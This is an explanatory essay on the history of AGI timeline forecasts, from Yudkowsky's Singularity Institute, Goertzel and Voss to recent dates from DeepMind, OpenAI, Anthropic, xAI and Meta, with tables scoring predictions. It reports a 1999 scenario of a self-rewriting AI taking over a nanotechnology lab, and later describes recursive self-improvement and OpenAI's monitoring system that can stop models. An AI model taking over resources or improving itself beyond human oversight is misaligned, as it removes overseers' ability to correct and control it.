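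In an October 1999 mailing-list message, *The next 100 months*, Yudkowsky (1999) hoped for a Singularity on 8 January 2008. He imagined a Singularity Institute borrowing the world's spare computing power that day. Its AI would start rewriting itself at nine in the morning and take over a small nanotechnology lab in the basement at ten, with the Singularity following at two in the afternoon. The message reads partly as a joke, but within a year he had helped to found an institute with that name.

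*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself repeatedly, becoming more intelligent each time. The target date was 2010, or preferably 2005, though Yudkowsky stated that this was not the most likely date. He also estimated when each of three technologies would arrive if nobody intervened and neither of the others came first. He put AI at 2020, uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) at 2040, and nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule) at 2010 or earlier. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology to follow soon after its invention, perhaps killing everyone, so he thought AI had to come first.

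Yudkowsky thought the work had to be done by 2010 because of a guess about when nanotechnology would arrive. He did not estimate how long it would take to write a seed AI. A 1995 magazine article had quoted the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler as predicting 2015. The median of this and other experts' guesses was 2012, and Yudkowsky moved the date earlier after reports of breakthroughs and large investments. The work was not done by 2010, and nobody has built the machines he feared.

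The deadline still determined much of the plan. He ruled out uploading because he saw no way to bring it forward by thirty years. He favoured open-source software and a whole AI industry because a single private team would probably be too slow. The deadline also made him willing to accept almost any kind of AI, and he wrote that people could not "afford to be picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get".

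In his plan, Yudkowsky proposed that the industry begin with tools that help programmers find errors, because he considered source code the natural domain of AI. AI companies now rely heavily on such tools in their own research. However, their models learned to code from examples, whereas he expected people to design most of the mind by hand.

Yudkowsky estimated that the project would need about $100,000 to start, and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. This would pay for one developer to work on Flare, a new programming language, while Yudkowsky worked on the AI's core design. He conceded that two full-time programmers were unlikely to bring about the Singularity, and hoped that foundations and Silicon Valley millionaires would later pay for many more. He also cited John McCarthy's estimate that AI needed about nine scientists of the rank of Einstein, Maxwell and Faraday, plus three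 tenths of a Manhattan Project. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, so three tenths of it would be about $600 million.

### How 2025 became 2008

Yudkowsky's draft design for a transhuman AI attracted enough collaborators to found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Atlanta (New Statesman, 2025). The institute opened in July 2000. By September he had marked large parts of the plan obsolete because he had come to think a private research team could write a seed AI with fewer resources.

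In January 2001 Jim Fehlinger, a member of the same mailing list, said that Yudkowsky's date had moved from 2035, as he remembered it, to 2025 and then 2008. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, replied that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond" the expected date, though his range still extended to 2020. He gave four reasons for the change.

The main reason was that he thought he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also lowered his estimate of the computing power it would need by three or four orders of magnitude. Neurons fire only about 200 times a second, and he argued that the brain uses most of its parallel hardware to make up for being so slow. The lower estimate alone could account for the new date. A factor of 1,000 to 10,000 is 10 to 13 doublings. If computers double in power every 18 months,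 that brings the date forward by 15 to 20 years, from 2025 to between 2005 and 2010.

His third reason was that nanotechnology, and to a lesser extent cognitive science and commercial AI, had moved faster than he expected. His last was that he had changed the question, from how absurd it was to think he would ever draw a pension to when he needed to do something if he wanted to do it before the Singularity. The first question calls for a late date that is still plausible and the second for an early one, so part of the apparent shift may have been a move from the late end to the early end of the same distribution.

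Samantha Atkins, also on the list, asked where she could find the design, the funding plan and some peer-reviewed evidence for the claim about the brain. Yudkowsky (2001) replied the next day that he had said he thought he knew how to do it, not that he had written it down. With the expected date seven years away, the institute still had to get tax-exempt status, turn the design into something engineers could work from, raise money and hire the engineers.

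According to the online archive Boys Who Cried AI, Yudkowsky guessed later that year, in *Creating Friendly AI*, that his team's seed AI would take off between 2005 and 2020, probably in 2008 or 2010. Torres's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (2025) lists several of these dates as evidence that Yudkowsky has been wrongly predicting the end of the world for decades. The list is a fair record of his overconfidence, but the dates were not all the same kind of claim.

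| When he gave it | Date | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 2021 | Projection from computing speeds |
| Soon afterwards | 2025 | Revised projection |
| October 1999 | 8 January 2008 | Hope |
| January 2000 | 2010, preferably 2005 | Deadline for beating nanotechnology |
| January 2000 | 2020 | Best guess for AI if nobody intervened |
| January 2001 | 2008, with a range up to 2020 | Expectation |
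| Later in 2001 | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | Expectation for his own team |

### From building the AI to making it safe

According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the website Timelines, the institute gained tax-exempt status in April 2001, formally began work on the Flare programming language that July, and cancelled it in 2003. In April 2003, Yudkowsky was still looking for "extremely bright programmers", and hoped to attract them by writing a book about rationality. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) had set out a theory that divided the mind into five layers, from code and the senses up through concepts and thoughts to deliberation. The institute never turned the theory into a working seed AI.

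The institute still had little money for its task. Peter Thiel, an investor who became its most prominent backer, matched $100,000 of donations in the winter of 2005–06. In 2009 two former employees stole $118,803 from it. In January 2008 the institute was running a blog, an interview series and an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, where DeepMind's founders later met Thiel.

By then its purpose had changed too. From 2000 to 2006, the institute's mission, as stated on its tax forms, was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". From 2007 the mission also included supporting other people's research on safe AI. By the 2013 version, the main aim was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and building such an intelligence was the last activity listed, to be done "as necessary".

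Yudkowsky changed his mind between 2000 and 2003, before any of the dates had passed, so the missed dates didn't cause this change. He had realised that a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily follow human morality, which meant that an AI that worked could be a catastrophe and finishing first was no longer enough. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) describes how, in late 2002, he looked back at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and saw how badly he had misjudged it.

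The new argument for the institute didn't depend on when AI would arrive. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarised it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). According to the argument, human values are a tiny part of what an AI could pursue, so an AI built without great care will have harmful goals, and somebody has to work out how to make its goals safe before anyone builds it. Someone who accepted this could support the work whether they expected AI in ten years or a hundred, though a short timeline would make the work more urgent. Karnofsky thought the argument skipped important steps, and GiveWell declined to recommend the institute to donors.

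The institute sold the summit in December 2012 and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) the following month. It cut back on public outreach and concentrated on the mathematics of safe AI. When Scientific American asked Yudkowsky about his work there, he spoke of working to "an unknown deadline" (*AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*).

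He gave a fuller explanation in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, his December 2021 essay attacking Cotra's anchors. He argued that the date of AGI depends on three factors, and that people can extrapolate only one of them, the supply of computing power. The other two include progress in cognitive science and algorithms, and ignorance of any one factor is enough to ruin the forecast. This criticism also applies well to his own 1996 essay. He has asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person who happens to share his name.

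MIRI now campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue that it is much easier to predict what a superintelligence would do than when somebody will build one. That position is easier to defend than a target of 2008, but critics have fewer chances to show that it is wrong.

### Goertzel's ten years

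Ben Goertzel has spent most of his career trying to build AGI, a term Legg suggested for Goertzel's book. His first company, Webmind, failed in 2001 as the dot-com boom ended. He then worked on a new design at Novamente, and in 2008 Novamente and the Singularity Institute helped launch OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. Novamente donated the code and designs it had developed since 2001, the institute gave a grant, and Google's summer programme for student programmers paid for 11 interns. Goertzel became the institute's director of research in 2007 but stepped down in 2010 after it lost interest in OpenCog.

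In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The New Atlantis (2009) reported from that year's Singularity Summit that he now said he had seven years left. The article also noted his caveat that it would take ten years "if we really tried". At that point he was still keeping to 2016, whereas forecasters often keep the interval the same and move the date later.

Goertzel later moved the date to 2024. In an essay reprinted in *It's coming, folks. Make sure you know WHAT it is!* (2014), he asked how a positive Singularity might get under way ten years from then. He argued that we should stop treating the question as a prediction about events outside our control, and could instead think about it as an athlete thinks before a game, or as the Manhattan Project's scientists thought when they began. He also cited George Dantzig, who as a student solved two famous open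 problems in statistics because he had mistaken them for homework.

This is reasonable advice about motivation but weak evidence about timing. Dantzig's story is told because he succeeded, while students who tried open problems and failed are rarely mentioned. The Manhattan Project also had more than confidence to rely on, because physicists had already split uranium and could measure how many neutrons it released. They could therefore calculate what a chain reaction would need. Goertzel had a design, but no comparable way to measure how far it was from AGI.

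OpenCog became a research platform and did not produce human-level AI by 2016. Goertzel later founded SingularityNET, a marketplace where AI programs can trade services, which raised about $36 million by selling digital tokens in 2017. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020) introduces him as its founder, the designer of OpenCog, and chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, which makes the humanlike robot Sophia. The second ten-year period also ended without a Singularity, in 2024.

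### Adaptive AI and the need for customers

Peter Voss tried to fund the development of AGI by selling it. He built a software company in South Africa and listed it on the Johannesburg stock exchange. After selling the company, he spent about ten years studying intelligence, according to Emerj's *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?*. In December 2001 he founded Adaptive AI to develop what *About Peter Voss* describes as a commercially viable, general-purpose AI engine.

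Adaptive AI finished a first version in 2008 and began selling it. Voss told Futurism, in *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI*, that selling it had helped validate the approach, but that customers wanted solutions to particular problems. "Our AGI research was essentially halted," he said. He therefore set up a successor in 2014, AGI Innovations, which raised $4 million and began a 30-month project to combine the earlier results into a better engine. Agiledrop's *Peter Voss* describes him as running Aigo, a chatbot platform. MPCR Lab's *Principles of AGI with Peter Voss* describes a public conversation in which he discussed why large language models may not lead to AGI.

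Voss's explanation differs from Goertzel's. He did find money, but it came from people who needed something that worked that year, and serving them left too little time for the research. An investor who expects a return in five years puts similar pressure on a project that may take twenty. A short timeline can help a founder raise money, because it makes general AI look like a product that will pay back in time. When the timeline slips, the company has to earn money from whatever it has already built.

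### Singularity University

Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in 2008, in the research park at NASA's Ames centre in Silicon Valley. Despite its name, it is not an accredited university. It sold courses and conferences to executives and entrepreneurs, teaching them that computing, biotechnology and other fields improve exponentially and that they should plan for this. In 2012 it bought the Singularity Summit from the Singularity Institute but, as Timelines notes, did not continue it in its original form.

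The school took its outlook from Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045, but it didn't schedule its work around them. It wasn't trying to build AGI, and its students were paying for advice about the next few years of business. A slower singularity would hardly have affected the courses, provided that computers kept getting cheaper. The school's commercial success or failure is therefore very weak evidence about whether Kurzweil is right.

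### Forecasts that depend on funding

Goertzel's ten-year forecast applied only if people really tried. Yudkowsky's forecast was also conditional. Around 2001, he called 2005 a target and thought he would have a reasonable chance of meeting it if somebody gave him $100 million a year, a thousand times the yearly budget in his plan. Nobody did, so strictly speaking the forecast was never tested.

Forecasts that assume full funding are legitimate. A donor deciding whether to give $100 million wants to know what will happen if she gives it, so a forecast that allows for her probable refusal is no use to her. But these forecasts can mislead people who hear only the year. Suppose an inventor thinks he has a 50% chance of success within ten years with full funding and a 2% chance without it, and that the chance of full funding is 5%. He could sincerely give a talk called "ten years to AGI" while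 putting his overall chance of success in that time at about 4% (0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 2%).

Whether Yudkowsky's conditional forecast can fail depends on how he states the condition. An accountant could check "$100 million a year from 2001", but if the condition is "if we really try", the failure itself can be taken as proof that nobody tried hard enough. A defender can also add requirements afterwards. Several AI companies have spent more than $100 million a year for over five years, and none had a machine like Yudkowsky's seed AI after five years. But they used other methods, so a defender could reply that the original plan needed his design as well as the money. With enough added requirements, no result would count against the forecast.

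In Yudkowsky's case the excuse is weaker than it seems. When he announced the plan in 2000, he gave the condition as "assuming we get started soon", and he and his colleagues founded the institute within seven months. He had also already allowed for the difficulty of finding funding, since he admitted in the plan that he was unlikely to find any particular funder but assumed he would find one somewhere. By 2001 he thought he needed fewer resources than before.

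*Creating Friendly AI* gave a range of 2005 to 2020, which was not conditional on funding. Yudkowsky later explained that his real guess had been about 2008 to 2015, and that he had widened it until a date outside the range seemed unlikely. The forecast failed when 2020 ended. Because he had deliberately left little room for a miss, this failure is stronger evidence about his forecasting than a single miss would be for someone who had left more.

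The early stages of a plan can partly test it even if the full funding never arrives. If an inventor claims he can build a programming language and the core of an AI for $300,000, and the rest for $100 million a year, a donor can pay for the first stage and judge the result. The institute began Flare and dropped it after two years. This is only weak evidence against the larger plan, because Yudkowsky had changed his design by the time the project ended.

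### What the cases can tell a forecaster

Planning around a date most clearly affected which risks looked acceptable. While Yudkowsky believed that nanotechnology would destroy the world by about 2010, he thought it reasonable to build an AI quickly and trust it to decide what to do next. Caution made sense only if there was time for it, or if a hastily built AI would be as deadly as the nanotechnology it was meant to beat. His conclusion followed fairly well from the deadline, so it mattered a great deal that the deadline rested on a few guesses about a different field.

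Dates had less influence on how long people persisted. Goertzel and Voss kept working on AGI after their early projects fell short, and MIRI survived by finding a purpose that didn't depend on its old schedule. The four cases aren't independent, since Goertzel worked for the Singularity Institute, which helped to fund his project.

Founders' forecasts of AGI are a biased sample of opinion. Somebody who thinks AGI is eighty years away is unlikely to found a company to build it, so founders tend to be the people who expect it earliest. Their forecasts should therefore be too early on average, even if most researchers have a sensible view.

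The failures provide almost no evidence about when AGI will arrive. A person who in 2000 expected AGI in 2030 and another who expected it in 2100 would both have been nearly certain that an institute planning to start with two programmers would not build it by 2010. The institute's failure to do so therefore gave neither of them a reason to change their forecast.

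## Timelines at today's AGI companies

Shane Legg worked at Goertzel's Webmind around 2000. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought it in 2014. DeepMind and its later rivals (OpenAI, Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI and Meta) have the money and computers that the early organisations lacked, and their leaders still predict when AGI will arrive. Most of the predicted dates fall between 2025 and the early 2030s, but they refer to quite different milestones.

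### DeepMind's 2028 and 2030

In June 2011 Legg answered questions from Alexander Kruel, a blogger who was asking AI researchers about risk. Assuming no war or other catastrophe, Legg gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. At the end of that year he wrote on his blog that his forecast was still "a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025". A log-normal curve with that mean and mode has a similar median, about 2027, but is narrower, with 80% of the probability between roughly 2021 and 2036 rather than 2018 and 2050.

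Legg has traced the forecast to Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book persuaded him that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades, making it increasingly worthwhile to find algorithms that could use them. In October 2023, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he again gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, defining AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive things people can typically do.

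By keeping his median at 2028 from 2011 to 2023, he implied that progress had gone better than he expected. His 2011 figures put perhaps 30% of the probability in years that had passed without AGI by 2023. If he had learned nothing else in the meantime, his median should have moved back to the early or mid 2030s.

Hassabis has said that the founders thought of AGI as a twenty-year project, which would put it at 2030. In May 2023 he told a Wall Street Journal conference that it could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away". At Davos in January 2026 he gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. He defines AGI more strictly than Legg does, requiring all the cognitive abilities people have, including the kind of creativity that led Einstein to general relativity. Their median forecasts are about two years apart, which the difference in definition could explain.

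DeepMind's safety researchers plan around similar dates. In an April 2025 paper on AGI safety, Legg and his colleagues called it plausible that by 2030 somebody would build AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They therefore favoured safety methods that the company could adopt quickly.

Genewein, Franklin and 12 colleagues, including Legg, are more guarded in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report written at Google DeepMind. They say AGI may come within reach "perhaps within the next decade or less". They multiply three annual growth rates: computing per dollar improves about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these increase effective computing power about 11-fold a year, which they round down to 10. At that rate, developers could have the equivalent of a thousand times today's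 computing power by the end of the decade.

They don't convert this into a date, because nobody knows how much capability the extra computing would buy. They think current methods may equally reach their limits by the end of the decade. They expect large changes even if the best models stop improving. If the cost of running an AI workload falls fourfold a year, one that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and about $1,000 in ten.

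### OpenAI: from superalignment to an automated researcher

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. OpenAI said that superintelligence seemed far off but "could arrive this decade". Like Yudkowsky's deadline of 2010, this one seems to have come from a guess about when the danger would arrive, since nobody had a way to estimate how long the work would take.

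The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power. The project's July 2027 deadline has not passed, but OpenAI abandoned the original plan after less than a year.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has mostly been less specific. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days from then is March 2030, three thousand is December 2032, and five thousand is 2038. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", but he gave no date. By August he was calling AGI "not a super useful term".

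OpenAI then set itself narrower goals. On a livestream in October 2025, Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A columnist called the dates a "very specific prediction" in The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, but Altman called them goals and said, "We may totally fail."

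On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of creating an automated research intern. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes the company's definition of the intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the goal, defined it and measured whether it had been met. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, therefore reports that the company met the goal by its own metrics.

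OpenAI's disclosures are consistent with a capable assistant that still needs a lot of supervision. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that people had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI also reported that its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every day its researchers worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure shows how much work the company gives to agents but gives little indication of how many researchers the agents could replace.

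The March 2028 goal is much harder to judge in advance. An "automated AI researcher" could be anything from a system that runs a project on a question somebody has chosen to the superhuman AI researcher that Lifland and colleagues forecast. OpenAI has also shifted from talking about AGI to recursive self-improvement (RSI). Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, remarked on the day of the announcement that RSI seemed to be OpenAI's "new AGI".

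Like the older term, recursive self-improvement (RSI) has no agreed meaning. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) found that some companies use it for any contribution AI makes to improving models, while others use it only for AI that improves models fully autonomously. On the loosest definition, RSI began years ago, when developers first used one generation of models to help write the code for the next.

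### Anthropic: late 2026 or early 2027

Anthropic gave the most precise date of any large AI company. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, it wrote that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027". Powerful AI would be able to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every interface available to a person doing digital work, reason on its own for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and other physical tools through a computer.

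Anthropic used the forecast to support its requests that the government tighten export controls on chips and aim for 50 gigawatts of new electricity for AI by 2027. The government would have had much less reason to act quickly if it had expected AGI in 2045.

The period Anthropic named has now begun. Genewein and colleagues list results that would have seemed remarkable when Anthropic wrote to the White House, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in one batch. But mathematics is unusually easy to check by machine, and the forecast covered most disciplines. Calling the forecast a success would require comparable results in subjects such as biology, where ideas have to be tested by experiment.

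In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, though it could also take considerably longer. He was describing how soon it could come, whereas Anthropic's 2025 submission gave the company's expectation, so the difference is not necessarily a delay. In June 2026 the company added that, if current trends held, AI would at some point in 2027 be able to do tasks that take a person weeks.

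In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. It said a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The date Anthropic forecast in 2025 was less than two years away, but OpenAI kept competing. The charter doesn't specify whose forecast counts, and OpenAI could answer that it didn't believe Anthropic's, or that Anthropic had predicted when powerful AI would emerge without claiming to be the company that would build it.

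### Musk and Meta

Musk has tended to predict early dates and then push them back. In July 2020 he told the New York Times that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years. In April 2024, when xAI was a year old, he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. At Davos in January 2026 he moved that date to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. His date for AI smarter than all of humanity combined moved from 2029 to 2030 or 2031.

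In October 2025 he also gave Grok 5, a planned xAI model, a 10% chance of reaching AGI. This claim is more careful than his others because it would still look reasonable if Grok 5 fell short. None of his forecasts includes a way to test whether a machine is smarter than a person when each is better at some things.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, committed the company to building general intelligence in January 2024 but told The Verge that he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that the rest of the decade would probably be decisive. This does not commit him to superintelligence arriving this decade, because these years could be decisive even if it arrives later.

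### The forecasts that have fallen due

The table lists dated forecasts from these companies' leaders that have reached their deadlines, together with one whose deadline is the end of 2026.

| Who and when | Forecast | Due | Outcome | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, December 2011 | A "proto-AGI" that has learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language | End of 2019 | Missed | Nobody formally, but no published system did all of this |
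| Musk, July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" | July 2025 | Missed | Musk, by giving later dates |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Missed | Musk, by giving later dates |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | AI that does the work of a mid-level engineer, "probably in 2025" | End of 2025 | Unclear | No agreed test |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce | End of 2025 | Agents arrived, effect on output unclear | Altman, for the agents |
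| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Disputed | Amodei, for Anthropic only |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Missed at Anthropic | Anthropic's own count |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI research intern | September 2026 | Met | OpenAI |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that can "figure out novel insights" are likely | End of 2026 | Met early in mathematics | OpenAI, with examples cited by Genewein and colleagues |

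Whether Amodei's 90% forecast came true depends on what counts as writing code. He said in October 2025 that it had come true inside Anthropic. But Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* gives the company's figure for May 2026, eight months after the deadline, as "more than 80 per cent" of the code merged into its production systems. Even if both statements are right, they cover only Anthropic, and his forecast was about code in general.

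The deadline for his 2023 forecast about an hour's conversation has also passed, but researchers have mostly tested shorter conversations. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 mistook the model for the person 73% of the time.

As one would expect, the companies have forecast their own products a year or less ahead more accurately than they have forecast machines surpassing people. OpenAI's forecast of an intern was closer to a production target than a prediction, since Pachocki could see what was in development and direct staff towards it. Meeting that target is some evidence that OpenAI knows what it can build in eleven months, but only weak evidence about what it can build by March 2028.

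### What the dates are used for

A forecast with a date can make an investment look urgent. TechCrunch reported in 2023 that Anthropic's pitch to investors described the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 as "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" in later rounds of model development. If so, a company that was right about AGI but raised money two years late would gain nothing from being right.

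Zuckerberg used a similar argument in September 2025 to explain how much Meta was spending on data centres. He said that if superintelligence is possible in three years but Meta builds as though it will take five, the company will be out of position, which he thought would be worse than misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars. On the livestream where OpenAI announced its research goals, Altman put the company's commitments at about 30 gigawatts of computing, which would cost about $1.4 trillion over the years.

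On Patel's podcast in February 2026, Amodei described the opposite danger, that of buying too much computing. He was fairly confident that very powerful AI would arrive within a few years but much less sure how quickly customers would pay for it. He said that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion of computing for a year in which it earned $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. Compute orders are therefore an imperfect guide to a company's timeline, because they also depend on the revenue it expects and how much debt it can bear. A company that expects AGI in two years may sensibly order less than a richer one that expects it in five.

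For a time, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave the two companies opposing interests in when OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, because Microsoft would then lose access to OpenAI's later technology. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration.

For safety, companies have mostly replaced dates with capability thresholds, such as those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which require set actions when a model reaches them, regardless of when that happens. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI must evaluate its models in several areas, including self-improvement, and add safeguards or delay a release if it finds the risk unacceptable.

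The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if, measured against how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, it helps as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical" means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it by a superhuman research agent, or by a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, if that pace lasted several months.

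Earlier in 2026, OpenAI said in its GPT-5.6 system card that none of the three models in that family reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. According to the passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the threshold. The lighter GPT-6.2 Sol does not meet it, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) also reports.

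The tests behind the rating are mostly engineering problems with a clear score, such as finding out why an experiment failed, writing a faster program for one of OpenAI's chips, or shortening the training of a small language model. They give little evidence of whether the model can choose a research direction. High is also far below Critical, and OpenAI assigned the rating itself, so the rating reflects the company's own view that the model is a very good assistant.

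The rating did have practical consequences. Before OpenAI widened its own use of Astra, it studied the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built a central system called Control Room that watches the models' work and can stop it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

### The calls to pace development

In September 2026, several people who had given short timelines asked for a slowdown. Pachocki published an essay, *An Alien Mind*, on the day OpenAI announced its research intern. Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* reports that he strongly expected the current pace of progress to lead to recursive self-improvement. Kahn reports that Pachocki hoped for a slowdown. He wanted development to continue under stronger oversight, with a coordinated slowdown when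 needed, so that AI would advance only as fast as confidence in its safety allowed.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen across the industry" and proposed that AI companies take in outside evaluators, coordinate with each other on the pace of progress, and seek cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to taking in evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and said OpenAI would match that commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

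OpenAI still aims to build an automated researcher. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which OpenAI published on 21 September, lists this first among the company's aims, which also include finding ways to keep people in the self-improvement loop. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, the post also said that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely. OpenAI therefore wants to automate much of AI research while keeping people involved. It hasn't said how far the automation should go, and Pogorelec reports that the company admits it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

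### Whose interests the dates serve

Critics often say that AI companies predict AGI soon because it attracts investors and staff. The timing of some announcements supports this claim. Zuckerberg published his essay on superintelligence on the day of a quarterly earnings report. He had set up a new laboratory a month earlier and was offering researchers very large sums to join it. OpenAI gave its 2026 and 2028 goals on the day it announced a restructuring that made it easier to raise money.

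But the companies' leaders held these beliefs before there was much to gain from them. Legg made his forecast when AGI was a fringe interest that could harm a researcher's reputation. In 2017, OpenAI's founders worried that whoever controlled AGI might become a dictator, in emails that were not written for investors and became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company. People without a stake in the companies give similar dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and was willing to lose his shares to stay free to criticise it, has some of the shortest timelines.

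The requests for a slowdown are harder to weigh. A company that only wanted to impress investors would have little reason to tell them that it doesn't know how to finish its main project safely, or to let outside evaluators in. But a company that warns its product may be too powerful to control is also claiming that the product is very powerful. A slowdown could also protect the companies already in front, and Business Today notes accusations that Anthropic, OpenAI and others are trying to control the market in the name of safety.

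A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its intentions than its proposals are. Anthropic acted alone on the evaluators, the least demanding of Amodei's three steps, and made the pace of development depend on its rivals. That is reasonable if slowing down alone would only give the lead to a less careful developer, but a company with no intention of slowing down could take the same position. OpenAI made a real sacrifice in August, when it paused work on an earlier Astra model that didn't meet its new security requirements. But ten weeks after Pachocki's essay, it released its first model with a High rating for self-improvement and charged developers 20% less for it than for the previous Astra.

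Musk has held both positions at once. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in the same month he incorporated xAI to build such models.

So the leaders probably believe roughly what they say about timing, and the calls for a slowdown are moderate evidence of that. But they could be sincere and still be wrong. Like the early founders, they are a self-selected group, and they work with colleagues who share their expectations and whose shares gain value if those expectations are right. The best reason to take their forecasts seriously is that they see unreleased models and internal data before anyone else, which helps much more with forecasts about next year than with forecasts about 2030.

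### Dissent inside the field

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, disagreed. In October 2024 he said that the systems he thought necessary for human-level AI would take years to get working, if not a decade. In September 2026 he still held that large language models would not lead to human-level intelligence.

One of LeCun's arguments is that text is a poor way to learn how the world works, and that AI needs to learn from something more like sight. He notes that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes alone. The text used to train a large language model comes to about the same amount and would take a person many thousands of years to read.

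This is a stronger argument against human-level AI in general than against the automation of AI research. Researchers do most of that work in code and text, and a system might do it well while still being bad at tasks a four-year-old finds easy. Developers also now train many models on images and video.

Other doubters had worked at the companies with the shortest timelines. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, because agents still couldn't learn continually from experience and lacked several other basic abilities. A month later Sutskever, by then running his own company, estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was five to twenty years away. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Los Angeles Times that attempts to use AI to train and improve new AI had brought minor improvements but no big creative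 leaps. In the same article Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, said the attempt was probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity" and that the companies were now much closer to such leaps.

The sceptics also have commercial interests. LeCun left Meta to found a company that builds the kind of system he expects to replace language models, and he needs investors to believe that his rivals' approach will fall short.

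## How past predictions turned out

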